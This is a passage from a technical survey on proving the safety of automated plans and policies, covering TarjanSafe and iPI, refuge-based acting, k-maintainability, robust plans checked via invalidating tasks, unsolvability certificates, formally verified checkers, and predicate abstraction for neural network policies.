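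TarjanSafe works forwards from the one state being checked. It tries an action, follows each outcome, and repeats the process from there. If an outcome is unsafe, it backs up and tries another action. If the search returns to a state it is still exploring, it has found a loop. A policy that can only move among such loops is safe forever if none of them contains a fail state. The algorithm is named after Robert Tarjan's method for finding sets of states that can all reach one another. If the first actions it tries happen to be safe, TarjanSafe examines only the states its final policy can reach.

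The weakness of TarjanSafe is that it can't record any state in a loop as safe until it has finished with the whole loop. Schmalz and Jain construct a model with d layers of two states each, where every state in one layer may lead to either state in the next, and the last layer leads back to the beginning. No state in the model is unsafe. TarjanSafe still has to follow all 2ᵈ paths before it can finish, because it keeps re-exploring states it has already visited. With 30 layers there are only 62 states but more than a billion paths. (The report gives the worst case as at least 2ᵐ, but the example has m = 2d + 2, so it establishes only about 2 to the power m/2. That is still exponential.)

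The third algorithm, iPI (short for "improved policy iteration"), starts with a guess at a policy and repairs it. In each pass, it explores the states the current policy can reach, visiting each at most once. Where the current action leads to a state known to be unsafe, it tries the next action in a fixed order, and if every action fails, it marks the state as unsafe. It stops when a pass meets no unsafe state or when the initial state is marked unsafe. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state, so there are at most n passes, each taking at most b × m steps.

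One pass isn't always enough. The algorithm may provisionally accept a state because it leads back to another state still under examination, and then find that the second state is unsafe. The next pass corrects the first state's acceptance.

In the experiments, each run had a limit of 12 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. The problems included versions of block stacking and parcel transport with uncertain outcomes, a truck on a line, and control tasks such as balancing an inverted pendulum. The algorithms had to decide whether states taken from runs of small neural-network policies were safe. iPI decided almost all of them within a second, and TarjanSafe did about equally well over the whole set. Both algorithms usually found either a safe loop quickly or a short proof that the initial state was unsafe.

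iPI and TarjanSafe differed on a new problem modelled on the game Flappy Bird. A bird flies up or down past obstacles, may or may not move forward on each turn, and returns to the left edge when it reaches the right. iPI scaled exponentially better on the problem's safe states, but the two performed similarly on its unsafe states because proving a state unsafe doesn't require searching every path. Schmalz and Jain designed this problem to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so it doesn't show how often the weakness matters in practice. But iPI is the better default because it was never significantly slower.

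TarjanSafe and iPI decide whether one state is safe at a time, but a start set may contain many states. A simple way to check them together is to add an artificial state with a single action whose possible outcomes are all the proposed initial states. The artificial state is safe exactly when all of them are. If it is unsafe, someone still has to find and remove the unsafe initial states.

### Faults and hopeless starts

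Safe states also help determine whether a policy caused harm through a bad decision or whether no policy could have done better. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, the paper that introduced TarjanSafe, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) call a state a "bug" if the policy is unsafe from there but some other policy would be safe. In their driving example, accelerating towards a wall is a bug, but an object crashing into the car is not if nothing could have prevented the collision.

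The fault is the bad decision, the one that can lead out of the safe states. Finding a bug isn't enough to identify it. If the car accelerates towards a wall, the state 27 steps earlier, when it turned a corner, is also a bug, even though the turn was harmless.

In the corridor with one-cell gusts, the policy that wrongly advances from cell 7 has only one fault, the advance itself. But all five cells on its failing run (0, 1, 3, 5 and 7) are bugs, because the original policy is safe from each of them. With two-cell gusts, the same run contains no bugs or faults, because no policy is safe from any cell, so retraining would not help.

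Jain and colleagues first search for failing runs. Their program estimates how close each possible next state is to breaking the safety condition, and steers the run towards the closest. It then works back along the run and decides whether each state is safe, saving the results to avoid repeating work. The steered search found many more failures than random sampling did in most of the problems with uncertain outcomes. No version of the search found any failures in block stacking, but this doesn't prove those policies safe. Verifying a given policy is a separate task with its own methods.

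The analysis found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Any failing run that begins in a safe state must contain a fault, because it passes from safe to unsafe. So the other 14 per cent must have begun in hopeless states, or in states whose safety the algorithm could not determine. A run can contain several faults because a bad decision sometimes turns out well. For example, a robot that advances from 7 in a calm moment reaches 8 safely and can make the same mistake later.

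The paper also measures how large a repair must be. A state is "r-safe" if some safe policy departs from the tested one at most r times on any run. If r is 1, one different decision per run is enough, which helps in judging how serious a bug is. However, the measure counts a repeated departure each time it occurs. In the corridor, the repair changes only the rule for cell 7, but the robot may return to cell 7 without limit, so no finite r is enough. In the experiments, a considerable fraction of the bugs could not be repaired with one departure, and proving that one departure was enough usually took longer than finding any safe policy. Limiting the departures helped more when the answer was negative, because the algorithm had fewer alternatives to rule out.

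### Moving between refuges

Exact computation may be too slow even for modest planning problems. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their agent moves between states where events cannot do it lasting harm, and crosses the dangerous states in between only when the crossing is certain to succeed.

They define a dead end as a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, for example because a ship has destroyed it. They call a state "safe" if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end. This is stricter than having a winning strategy, so "refuge" is a clearer name. An agent in a refuge can wait indefinitely. In the corridor with one-cell gusts, the robot has a winning strategy from every cell, but no cell is a refuge, because continued gusts would eventually push a robot that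 stands still over the edge.

The method assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and that its own actions have predictable results. Agent and environment take turns, and in its turn the environment may trigger any set of events that don't interfere with one another. Experts have to describe the refuges in advance. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a robust plan, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever events occur. If it finds one, it carries it out.
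2. Otherwise it plans as if no events would occur, but with a limit on the number of consecutive actions that may end outside a refuge. The limit starts at one and rises until a plan exists or the limit reaches a preset maximum.
3. It carries out the longest opening part of this plan that is certain to work and to end in a refuge, and then observes the world again.
4. If there is no such part, it looks for a robust detour to the next refuge on the plan. If there is no detour either, it waits and tries again.

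If the agent starts in a refuge, it is back in a refuge at the end of every cycle. In one example, an underwater vehicle needs five steps to get across a ship's lane, and the ship needs eight to interfere, so the vehicle crosses. At a second crossing, the ship could arrive in time to interfere, so the vehicle stops, observes where the ship is, and passes behind it. This is safe because the ship only moves forwards.

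Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on six problems with the underwater vehicle and six with an agent crossing platforms that shrink and vanish. They ran each method 100 times on each problem. The table gives the lowest and highest number of successful runs among the six problems of each kind.

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49 to 98 | 1 to 24 |
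| Replan after every event | 47 to 93 | 0 to 15 |
| Head for a refuge when a dead end is near | 80 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
| Move between refuges | 100 | 100 |

They also gave the problems to PRP, a planner that computes a complete policy for uncertain outcomes. PRP solved only the smallest vehicle problem, in 987 seconds, and none of the other eleven within half an hour, although all of them have solutions. The refuge method planned for an average of 0.41 seconds on the smallest problem and about seven seconds on the slowest. However, the method is meant for problems like these, where refuges are close together.

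With the refuge method, the agent may never reach its goal. Suppose it has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row. A large platform can vanish in three steps, so no fixed sequence of actions is certain to succeed. A policy that reacts to the platforms' sizes could still get the agent across. The agent would step onto the first platform, wait until the others were large enough, and step back if the first became small. The refuge method can't find this policy, so the agent stays where it is forever. This failure may be acceptable for an expensive underwater vehicle, because the vehicle comes to no harm.

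### Restoring a condition after the disturbances stop

Some conditions are impossible to maintain all the time but easy to restore. For example, a customer service department may want an empty inbox, but it can't stop messages from arriving. Requiring the inbox to always be empty is therefore too strict. Requiring it to eventually become empty after every message is also too strict, because messages may arrive faster than anyone can answer them. But a clerk who clears the inbox at every opportunity is still doing better than one who never tries.

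Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008) express this difference as k-maintainability in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. Let E be the set of states in which the condition holds. A policy k-maintains E from a start set if, from every state that can arise under the policy and outside events, the agent reaches E within k steps, provided no event interrupts those steps. If an event does interrupt a recovery, it leads to another state that can arise, and the same guarantee applies from there.

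In temporal logic, the condition needs a marker, "interfered", that is true in every state an outside event has just produced. Ordinary temporal formulas can't otherwise distinguish a change the agent made from one that happened to it. If Stepₖ(φ) means that φ holds now or within the next k steps, the requirement on every run is

□ Stepₖ(interfered ∨ E).

In words, in any stretch of k steps either an event interferes or the condition holds.

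One of their examples has two buffers with room for three objects each. Objects arrive in the first buffer at unpredictable times, and the agent moves them to the second, where it processes them one by one. The goal is to keep the first buffer empty. No policy can guarantee that the first buffer will ever be empty again, because objects may keep arriving. In the worst case, when both buffers are full, the agent needs three steps to process the objects in the second buffer and three to move the others across, so the condition is 6-maintainable. Emptying both buffers takes three more steps, so that condition is 9-maintainable.

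The algorithm for finding such a policy also works backwards. For each state it keeps a lower bound on the number of undisturbed steps needed to reach E, and raises the bounds until they stop changing. A state is hopeless if it needs more than k steps, or if an event can lead from it to a hopeless state. If no initial state is hopeless, the algorithm outputs a policy, and it always finds one if one exists. The running time is proportional to k times the size of the model when the model lists its states individually. For models described by variables, Baral and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case is exponential, the same difficulty that defeated Prop-U. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States* later extends the notion to policies that output sequences of actions and to simultaneous actions.

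Unlike the game and the refuge method, k-maintainability doesn't assume that the agent and environment take turns, so any number of events may occur between two actions. But it guarantees nothing if the events never pause for k steps, and the condition may be false until the agent restores it. It therefore suits keeping a room tidy or an inbox empty much better than avoiding collisions.

It can't rescue the robot in the two-cell wind either, because the gusts may push the robot over the drop before any pause, and no action leads back. If the drop were a ditch the robot could climb out of in one step, the condition "the robot is on cells 0 to 4" would be 5-maintainable, because the robot would need one step to reach cell 8 and four more to reach cell 4.

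## Proving a fixed sequence of actions safe against outside events

A fixed sequence of actions is the simplest plan to prove safe. The agent makes no choices once it starts, so only the disturbances vary from one run to the next. The refuge method needs such proofs because its agent leaves a refuge only when a sequence is certain to reach the next one. Chrpa and Karpas also mention using them to check emergency instructions in advance against circumstances such as a power cut.

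### Robust plans

A plan is robust if it succeeds whatever events occur. The exact definition follows the set of states the agent might be in. For any set of states X, let δ(X) be the set of all states that some finite sequence of events can produce from a member of X. The empty sequence counts, so δ(X) always contains X itself. Let I be the initial state, a₁ to aₙ the actions and G the goal. Then

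R₀ = δ({I})

Rᵢ = δ(the set of results of taking aᵢ in the states of Rᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

(Chrpa and Karpas write S₀ to Sₙ for these sets. The letter R avoids confusion with the start set S₀.) The plan is robust if both of these hold:

- for every i from 1 to n, the precondition of aᵢ holds in every state of Rᵢ₋₁;
- the goal G holds in every state of Rₙ.

R₀ contains every state the agent might face when it takes its first action, R₁ every state it might face at the second, and so on. Events may occur before the first action and after the last.

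A robust plan must work when no event occurs, so it is also an ordinary plan for the same task without events. A quick way to rule out a robust plan is therefore to run an ordinary planner on the task without events. If the planner proves that no plan exists, no robust plan exists either.

Chrpa and Karpas also describe robustness in terms of the variables that events can disturb. A variable is "affected" at step i if it has different values in two states in Rᵢ. According to their lemma, a plan is robust exactly when no action has a precondition on a variable affected at the previous step, and the goal includes no variable affected at the end.

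The lemma also needs the plan to work when no event occurs, a condition the paper doesn't state. In a world without events, no variable is ever affected, so the lemma as printed would make every sequence robust, including one whose first action is impossible. With the extra condition, the proof is short. Rᵢ₋₁ includes the state from the run without events, and the precondition of aᵢ holds there. If all the states in Rᵢ₋₁ agree on the variables in that precondition, the precondition holds in all of them. Conversely, if the precondition holds in all of them, they must agree on its variables.

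An affected variable can become certain again only through an action that sets it without first requiring it to have some value. For example, a robot that pushes a door shut, whether or not it was open, makes the door's state certain until the next event. Chrpa and Karpas call variables that can be reset this way "unguarded". Any other variable, once affected, stays affected for the rest of the plan. If the goal includes such a variable, a planner can abandon a partial plan as soon as an event could change that variable.

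### Adding a safety condition and a start set

The definition guarantees success, but it covers safety only where harm would make the plan fail. This is enough for the underwater vehicle, because it can't take any further action if a ship destroys it. The definition doesn't protect a diver in the same water if no precondition or goal mentions the diver. It also allows only one initial state. Two small extensions, neither of them in the paper, turn the definition into the guarantee given as a formula in the first section.

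Adding a safety condition C to the goal and to every action's precondition means that every state in R₀ to Rₙ must satisfy C. These are all the states the plan can reach, since each set contains the states immediately after an action and those that later events produce. Rₙ is closed under events, so C continues to hold after the plan ends, until the agent acts again.

Replacing {I} with S₀, so that R₀ = δ(S₀), and leaving the rest unchanged covers a start set. Any variable that differs between the initial states is then affected from the beginning. A fixed sequence can therefore cover several initial states only if their differences are irrelevant to it. A plan that begins "move from cell 1 to cell 2" can't cover a start set in which the vehicle may be in cell 3. Conformant planning, the older field that inspired robust plans, has the same limitation because it looks for fixed sequences that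 work when the agent can't observe the state.

### Turning the proof into a planning problem

The sets R₀ to Rₙ may be far too large to list. The exact method in the paper avoids listing them by giving an ordinary planner the opposite job, which is to find a way for events to break the plan. Chrpa and Karpas construct a classical planning task, meaning one with a known initial state, predictable actions and no outside events. They call it the invalidating task. Its construction from a plan a₁ to aₙ has six steps:

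1. Add a dummy action aₙ₊₁ at the end of the plan. Its precondition is the goal, and it has no effects. Failing to reach the goal then becomes one more case of a failed precondition.
2. Add markers applied₀ to appliedₙ₊₁, which record how much of the plan the agent has carried out. Only applied₀ is true at first. Add a marker "broken", which is false at first.
3. Turn every event into an action that the planner may choose.
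4. Replace each aᵢ by a copy that also requires appliedᵢ₋₁ to be true and appliedᵢ to be false, and that makes appliedᵢ true. The planner can then use the plan's actions only in their original order, and only once each.
5. For each aᵢ, each variable in its precondition, and each wrong value of that variable, add an "alarm" action. The alarm is possible only if aᵢ is the next action in the plan and the variable has the wrong value. Its effect is to make "broken" true.
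6. Make "broken" the goal of the new task.

Any solution to this task takes some of the plan's actions in order, mixes events in between, and ends with an alarm. Each solution shows, step by step, one way the plan can fail. If no solution exists, no combination of events can make any precondition false or prevent the goal, so the plan is robust. Chrpa and Karpas prove that the plan is robust if and only if the task has no solution.

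Both extensions fit into the same construction. For a safety condition, it includes an alarm at each step for each way of violating the condition. If the condition forbids a combination of facts, such as "the file no longer exists and there is no copy on tape", the alarm requires all of them to hold at once. For a start set, applied₀ is false at first, and each initial state has its own opening action, possible only while applied₀ is false. The opening action gives every variable its value in that state and makes applied₀ true, so it cancels any changes events may have made before it.

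### A vehicle crossing a ship's lane

In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle is in cell 1 of a row of four and has to collect a sample from cell 4. A ship waits beside cell 3 and can sail into it. The plan is to move to cell 2, then cell 3, then cell 4, and collect the sample.

R₀ contains two states, one with the ship in its waiting place and one with the ship in cell 3. The first move is possible in both, because it only requires the vehicle to be in cell 1 and cell 2 to be free. R₁ also contains two states. In one of them the ship is in cell 3, so the second move is impossible and the plan is not robust. In the lemma's terms, the second move depends on an affected variable, "cell 3 is free".

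The invalidating task for this plan has a three-step solution. The vehicle moves to cell 2, the ship moves to cell 3, and the alarm for the second move becomes possible because cell 3 is occupied. An engineer can see from these steps where the plan fails and why.

Chrpa and Karpas also extend the domain so that the vehicle can dive wherever the water is deep and a ship can hit it only on the surface. If the water is deep in cells 2, 3 and 4, the following plan is robust.

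| Action | What the action needs | Can the ship prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move to cell 2 | vehicle on the surface in cell 1, cell 2 free | No, cell 2 is outside its lane |
| Dive | vehicle in cell 2, deep water there | No |
| Move to cell 3 | vehicle underwater in cell 2, deep water in cell 3 | No |
| Move to cell 4 | vehicle underwater in cell 3, deep water in cell 4 | No |
| Surface | vehicle in cell 4, cell 4 free | No, cell 4 is outside its lane |
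| Collect the sample | vehicle in cell 4 | No |

Every action also requires the vehicle to be intact, and the ship can't damage the vehicle because it is underwater whenever it is in the lane. A planner working on the invalidating task can sail the ship back and forth forever without making any alarm possible.

### How hard the exact problem is

Deciding whether a fixed sequence is robust is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a classical planning task has a solution. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Checking robustness is no harder than this planning problem, because a verifier can build the invalidating task and decide whether it has a solution.

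Verifying a fixed sequence of actions is also no easier than classical planning in the worst case, even when the sequence is empty. We can turn any classical planning task into a verification problem by making all its actions events and adding one more event, which sets off an alarm and is possible only when the task's goal holds. The empty plan, in which the agent does nothing, is then safe from the alarm exactly when the original task has no solution. All the difficulty lies in working out what the events can do together.

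In practice, proving that a task has no solution tends to be harder than finding one. A planner can stop at the first solution it finds, but it has to rule out every sequence to prove that none exists. Developers have also given proofs of unsolvability less attention. When Chrpa and Karpas wrote, there had been nine International Planning Competitions but only one competition for proving tasks unsolvable.

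Finding a robust plan from scratch may be harder still. If Rᵢ is a subset of a later set Rⱼ, the planner can drop the actions between them, because the rest of the plan works from every state in Rⱼ and therefore from every state in Rᵢ. A shortest robust plan never contains such a pair, so it never repeats a set, and its length is at most the number of sets of states. That number is doubly exponential in the number of variables. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether a robust plan exists, but Chrpa and Karpas believe the true difficulty is lower than this bound.

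### The relaxed test

Their second method runs in polynomial time. It doesn't track which states are possible. For each variable, it keeps only a list of the values the variable might have:

1. Start each list with the variable's initial value.
2. Find every event whose required values all appear in the lists, and add the values that the event sets. Never remove a value. Repeat until no further event becomes possible.
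3. Check the next action. For every variable in its precondition, the list must contain the required value and no other. If it contains anything else, stop and report that the test could not verify the plan.
4. Apply the action by replacing the list of each variable it sets with the single new value. Return to step 2.
5. After the last action, expand the lists once more and check the goal in the same way.

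Step 2 treats a new value as if it didn't delete the old one. Planning researchers call this delete relaxation and have long used it to estimate how far a state is from the goal.

The test is sound. The relaxed events can do everything the real events can, so each variable's list includes every value the variable takes in any state of Rᵢ. If the list contains a single value, no event can have changed that variable.

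In the first plan for crossing the lane, the list for "cell 3 is free" grows to contain both true and false before the vehicle moves, so the test fails at the second move. The diving plan passes. Only the agent's own actions set the vehicle's position and depth, so those lists never contain more than one value each. The ship can hit the vehicle only when the vehicle is on the surface and in cell 3, and the lists never contain both facts at once.

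This result depends on relaxing the events but not the agent's actions. A standard delete relaxation of the whole invalidating task would still treat "on the surface" as true when the vehicle reached cell 3, because the vehicle was on the surface earlier, and would then predict a collision that can't happen. Chrpa and Karpas point out that the two relaxations can give different results.

The relaxed test rejects some robust plans because it ignores the fact that events can use things up. In the example of the ship with limited fuel, the fuel is high, low or empty, and each move lowers it by one level. A ship that starts with high fuel can therefore move only twice, and a vehicle can safely cross its lane three cells from where the ship starts. The relaxed test adds "low" to the list of fuel levels without removing "high", so it marks every cell in the lane as possibly occupied and rejects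 any plan that crosses the lane, even at cells the ship can't reach. The exact method accepts the safe crossings because each state in the invalidating task has only one fuel level.

### Results on three domains

Chrpa and Karpas tested both methods on the plain and extended underwater domains and on a third domain with service robots. These robots have two hands each and carry items between rooms that open onto a corridor. Some items are fragile, and two events can damage them. A fragile item may crack if the robot holding it has something in its other hand, and it may break if the robot carrying it is in the corridor with another robot. A plan is robust if it never makes either event possible.

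Each domain had six problems, all with a robust plan. LAMA, a classical planner, first produced a plan for each problem while ignoring the events. Both methods then checked these plans, with LAMA also working on the invalidating tasks. The verification times in the table include the time to find the plan. The last column gives the time for a separate program that searches for robust plans directly.

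| Domain | Plans found robust (by both methods) | Exact method (seconds) | Relaxed test (seconds) | Search for a robust plan (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, plain | 5 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 863 |
| Underwater vehicle, extended | 1 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 15.9 |
| Service robot | 2 of 6 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 58 |

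Excluding the time to find the plan, the relaxed test was two to three times as fast as the exact method. It missed none of the eight robust plans, which is encouraging, but the two methods were unlikely to disagree on these problems. None of the domains has a resource, such as fuel, that events use up, and in all eight cases LAMA proved the invalidating task unsolvable by establishing that its goal was unreachable, without a long search. The problems were also small, with grids of at most six by six cells, so the run times can't be used to judge how the exact method performs on problems closer to its worst case.

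The high pass rate in the plain domain comes from how Chrpa and Karpas laid out the problems. The ships sailed in the middle columns with a vehicle on each side, so an ordinary plan usually kept each vehicle to its own side. In the one plan that failed, a single vehicle collected everything. In the extended domain, nothing required LAMA's plans to include diving, so almost all of them crossed the lanes on the surface.

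The program for finding robust plans tries action sequences in order of length and applies the relaxed test at each step. It found a plan for all 18 problems within the 15-minute limit, though two took over 14 minutes. For the ten problems where LAMA's plan had failed, the robust plan was only two to four actions longer. For the two slowest problems, LAMA's plan had already passed in less than a third of a second, so it makes sense to check an ordinary plan first and search for a robust one only if the check fails.

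### What the events may do between two actions

A robust plan has to work whatever finite sequence of events occurs between one action and the next. This requirement is stricter than in the 2020 work on refuges, which allowed only one set of independent events in each turn, meaning events whose order doesn't affect the result. That work also assumed fairness, which roughly means that an event with endless opportunities to occur will eventually occur, so a ship that blocks the way, for example, will at some point sail on.

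Chrpa and Karpas consider both assumptions strong. Actions and events can take different amounts of time, so several events may occur during one slow action, and nothing guarantees that events are fair. Allowing any finite sequence of events removes the need to know how long anything takes. They adopted this approach from research on social laws, rules that keep agents from interfering with each other.

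The drawback is that acting quickly cannot make a plan robust. In the refuge method, a vehicle that needed five steps to cross a lane could go ahead because the ship needed eight to interfere. Here the ship can sail the length of its lane between two of the vehicle's actions, so no crossing on the surface is robust, however far away the ship is. The robot in the gusty corridor had a safe policy from all nine cells when there was one gust per turn, but an unlimited series of gusts can blow it over the edge even before its first action.

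A modeller who knows that events are limited can build the limit into the domain model. In the corridor, one could add a variable that each action sets to "gust available" and each gust sets to "gust spent", so that at most one gust can occur between actions. The relaxed test ignores this limit for the same reason that it ignores fuel, so such a model is useful only with the exact method, which is slower.

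A fixed sequence also has no way to respond to what the agent sees. Suppose a ship sails down its lane once and never turns back. A vehicle could wait at the edge until the ship had passed, but a robust plan has no step for checking whether it has, and doesn't control when the next action happens. The benchmark problems can't show how often this matters, because Chrpa and Karpas designed all of them to have robust plans.

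*On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) keeps the order of actions fixed but lets the agent wait. Each action has a "wait-for" condition that specifies when the agent may take it. Chrpa and Karpas show that this form is enough for every problem that a fixed order with waiting can solve, and they give a sound algorithm that checks a sequence and assigns the conditions. A follow-up, *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, covers how to produce plans. Unlike a fixed sequence without waiting, this approach requires the agent to sense the world, and the agent may wait forever if a condition never becomes true. If the agent has to choose between different actions according to what has happened, it needs a policy.

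### Trusting the verdict

One of the exact method's two verdicts is easier to check than the other. If the invalidating task has a solution, anyone can replay that solution's list of actions and events. If it has none, the planner reports only that it searched exhaustively and found nothing. Chrpa and Karpas counted a plan as robust when LAMA reported that no solution existed. If a bug makes the planner overlook solutions, the verifier built on it will approve dangerous plans and is therefore unsound, even though the theorem behind it is correct.

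Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, make the planner also produce evidence when it reports that a task is unsolvable. This evidence, called a certificate, describes a set of states. A separate program checks that the set contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of it. Such a set is an inductive invariant, with goal states in place of unsafe ones. In the invalidating task, the goal states are those in which events have broken the plan, so a certificate for that task is an inductive invariant for the plan under every sequence of events. For the diving plan, the set could contain the states where "broken" is false, the vehicle is intact and at the position and depth that the plan has reached, and the ship is somewhere in its lane. Every unsolvable task has a certificate, because its set of reachable states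 qualifies.

For each action o, the checker tests whether φ ∧ τ implies φ′, where φ is the formula that describes the set, τ describes how o changes a state, and φ′ is φ applied to the state after the action. This requires no search, and with suitable representations, such as binary decision diagrams, it takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate. But the certificate may be very large. Unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers believe, some unsolvable tasks have no short certificate of any kind that a program could check quickly. Where delete relaxation is enough to prove a task unsolvable, the certificate is tiny. It is a list of facts that no action could bring about even if nothing were ever deleted, with the statement that none of them holds.

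Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to an existing planner and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks, using two methods of estimating distance to the goal. The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the checker had four hours.

| Method of estimating distance | Proved unsolvable by the original planner | Certificate produced | Certificate confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation | 212 | 136 | 123 |
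| Merge-and-shrink (a simplified copy of the state space) | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Between 58 and 70 per cent of the planner's verdicts ended with a confirmed certificate. In the remaining cases, the planner produced no certificate or the checker ran out of time or memory. The checker found no incorrect certificates. This was a first implementation with little optimisation.

With a confirmed certificate, users no longer have to trust the planner, but they still have to trust the checker, which is an ordinary C++ program. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) found a critical bug in Helve, the checker for a later certificate system by the same group. One of Helve's rules should have tested whether one set of actions was contained in a second. Because of a wrong variable name, it compared the second set with itself, so the test always succeeded.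 In theory, this rule can be used to "prove" any task unsolvable unless its initial state already satisfies the goal. An unrelated restriction makes Helve reject the general form of this false proof, but Nicodemus explains that versions adapted to particular tasks would work.

Nicodemus was writing a replacement checker in Lean 4, a language for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. The proof that the new checker accepts only unsolvable tasks was complete by January 2026, but the checker could not yet process real certificates because the parts that represent sets of states were missing.

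A verified checker for ordinary plans has existed for longer. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that their program accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan leads from the initial state to the goal. They also found bugs in the two validators that planning researchers normally used. One of these, VAL, could treat two different facts as the same if their object names formed the same string when joined. It treated a precondition about the objects OA and OB as satisfied by a fact about O and AOB, so it could accept an incorrect plan. This error had not appeared on the standard competition problems. The verified program was about as fast as VAL.

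This validator can confirm that a plan works when no event occurs. It can also confirm a solution to the invalidating task, which shows that the plan is not robust. It can't confirm that a plan is robust, because that requires showing that the invalidating task has no solution. Abdulaziz and Lammich suggested building a verified checker for unsolvability certificates, which Nicodemus later began. The validator's correctness proof also assumes that Isabelle is sound and that the formal definition of a valid plan matches what people mean by one. That definition is 50 lines long, against 224 for the corresponding code in VAL, so it is at least short enough to read. The parser that reads the files and the command-line program that displays the result are unverified. The original validator accepts problems in the standard planning language. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), in *AI Planning Languages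 Semantics*, added a verified checker for a format with multi-valued variables, which the definition of robust plans also uses.

Another approach is to verify the planner, so that its verdicts need no certificate. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) proves in Lean 4 that its implementation of A*, a standard search algorithm, always finds a solution on a finite graph if one exists, so when the program reports no solution, there is none. The paper leaves the parser, and the step that replaces the variables in general actions with particular objects, to future work. For planning with durations, *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) translates the problem into a network of timed automata (automata with clocks) and checks the result of a model checker. A model with durations could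 in principle represent how long a ship takes to sail down its lane, which the definition of robust plans deliberately leaves out.

None of these tools checks that the invalidating task matches the plan and events it was built from. Chrpa and Karpas proved their construction correct on paper, but a program has to carry it out. If that program left out an event, the planner could produce a valid certificate for the wrong task. The same would happen if the event were missing from the domain model, and somebody would then have to add it and rerun the whole check.

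## Proving a policy safe from a whole set of initial states

A policy, unlike a fixed sequence of actions, can act differently on every run, so a proof has to cover its choice in every state reachable from the start set. A verifier can look up each choice if the policy is a short list of rules, as in the corridor, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights which states will lead to a particular action.

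A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the networks that verifiers handle best, the neuron then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The last layer has one output per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output.

Computing the network's choice in one state is easy, but determining whether any state in a large set leads to a given action is much harder, because each neuron may be active for some of those states and inactive for others. Two hidden layers of 64 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The problem is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues point out, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

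### Single decisions and whole runs

A step-wise tool checks one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs X, such as all sensor readings close to a given one, and a set of forbidden outputs Y. Some tools search for an input in X whose output lies in Y. Others compute an outer bound, which is a set containing every output the policy can produce from X. If the bound and Y don't overlap, no input in X leads to a forbidden output. If they do overlap, the bound may be too loose, so the tool splits X into smaller parts and computes a bound for each.

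To cover whole runs, a verifier also needs the domain model. Bounded model checking, the most direct way to include it, uses a solver to check whether any run of at most L steps from the start set reaches an unsafe state. The solver has to handle L copies of the network, one for each decision, and even if it proves that no such run exists, a run could still reach an unsafe state at step L + 1.

### Policy predicate abstraction

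In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, showed how to prove safety for runs of any length while reasoning about only one decision at a time. Their method, policy predicate abstraction, works on domain models whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. Disturbances are again folded into the actions' possible outcomes. The method needs three things besides the model and the policy:

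- a start condition φ₀, which is true in exactly the states of the start set;
- an unsafety condition φᵤ, which is true in exactly the unsafe states;
- a set of predicates, which are simple comparisons such as x = 7 or x ≤ y.

An abstract state is one combination of truth values for the predicates, and it represents all the real states with that combination. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 abstract states, however many real states there are.

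There is an abstract transition from A to B if the policy can take the agent from at least one real state in A to a real state in B. In other words, there must be a state s and an action a such that

- s is in A;
- a is possible in s;
- some outcome of a in s is in B;
- π(s) = a.

The verifier passes each of these queries to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The last condition includes the whole network, with two cases for every neuron, but each query needs only one copy of it.

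The verifier begins with every abstract state that contains a start state and follows abstract transitions until it finds no new abstract states. If none of the abstract states it found contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because every step of a real run has a matching abstract transition and so no run can leave these abstract states. The real states in these abstract states form an inductive invariant.

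A different start condition requires a new computation, but the method is fast enough to use because it searches only the states the policy can reach from one start set.

### An example with two variables

This example extends one in the paper. Let x and y be whole numbers from 0 to 5, and let a state be unsafe if x < y. The agent can wait, which changes nothing. It can also lower x by 1 if x ≥ y and x > 0. In the start set, y is 2 and x is anything from 2 to 5.

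The single predicate x ≥ y gives two abstract states. A contains the 21 states where the predicate is true, and B contains the 15 unsafe states where it is false.

If the agent could choose any action, there would be an abstract transition from A to B, because the constraints

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y

have solutions, such as x = y = 1. Now suppose the policy lowers x when x > y and waits when x = y. A transition from A to B would then require x > y and x − 1 < y, which is impossible for whole numbers. The verifier never gets beyond A, so the policy is safe.

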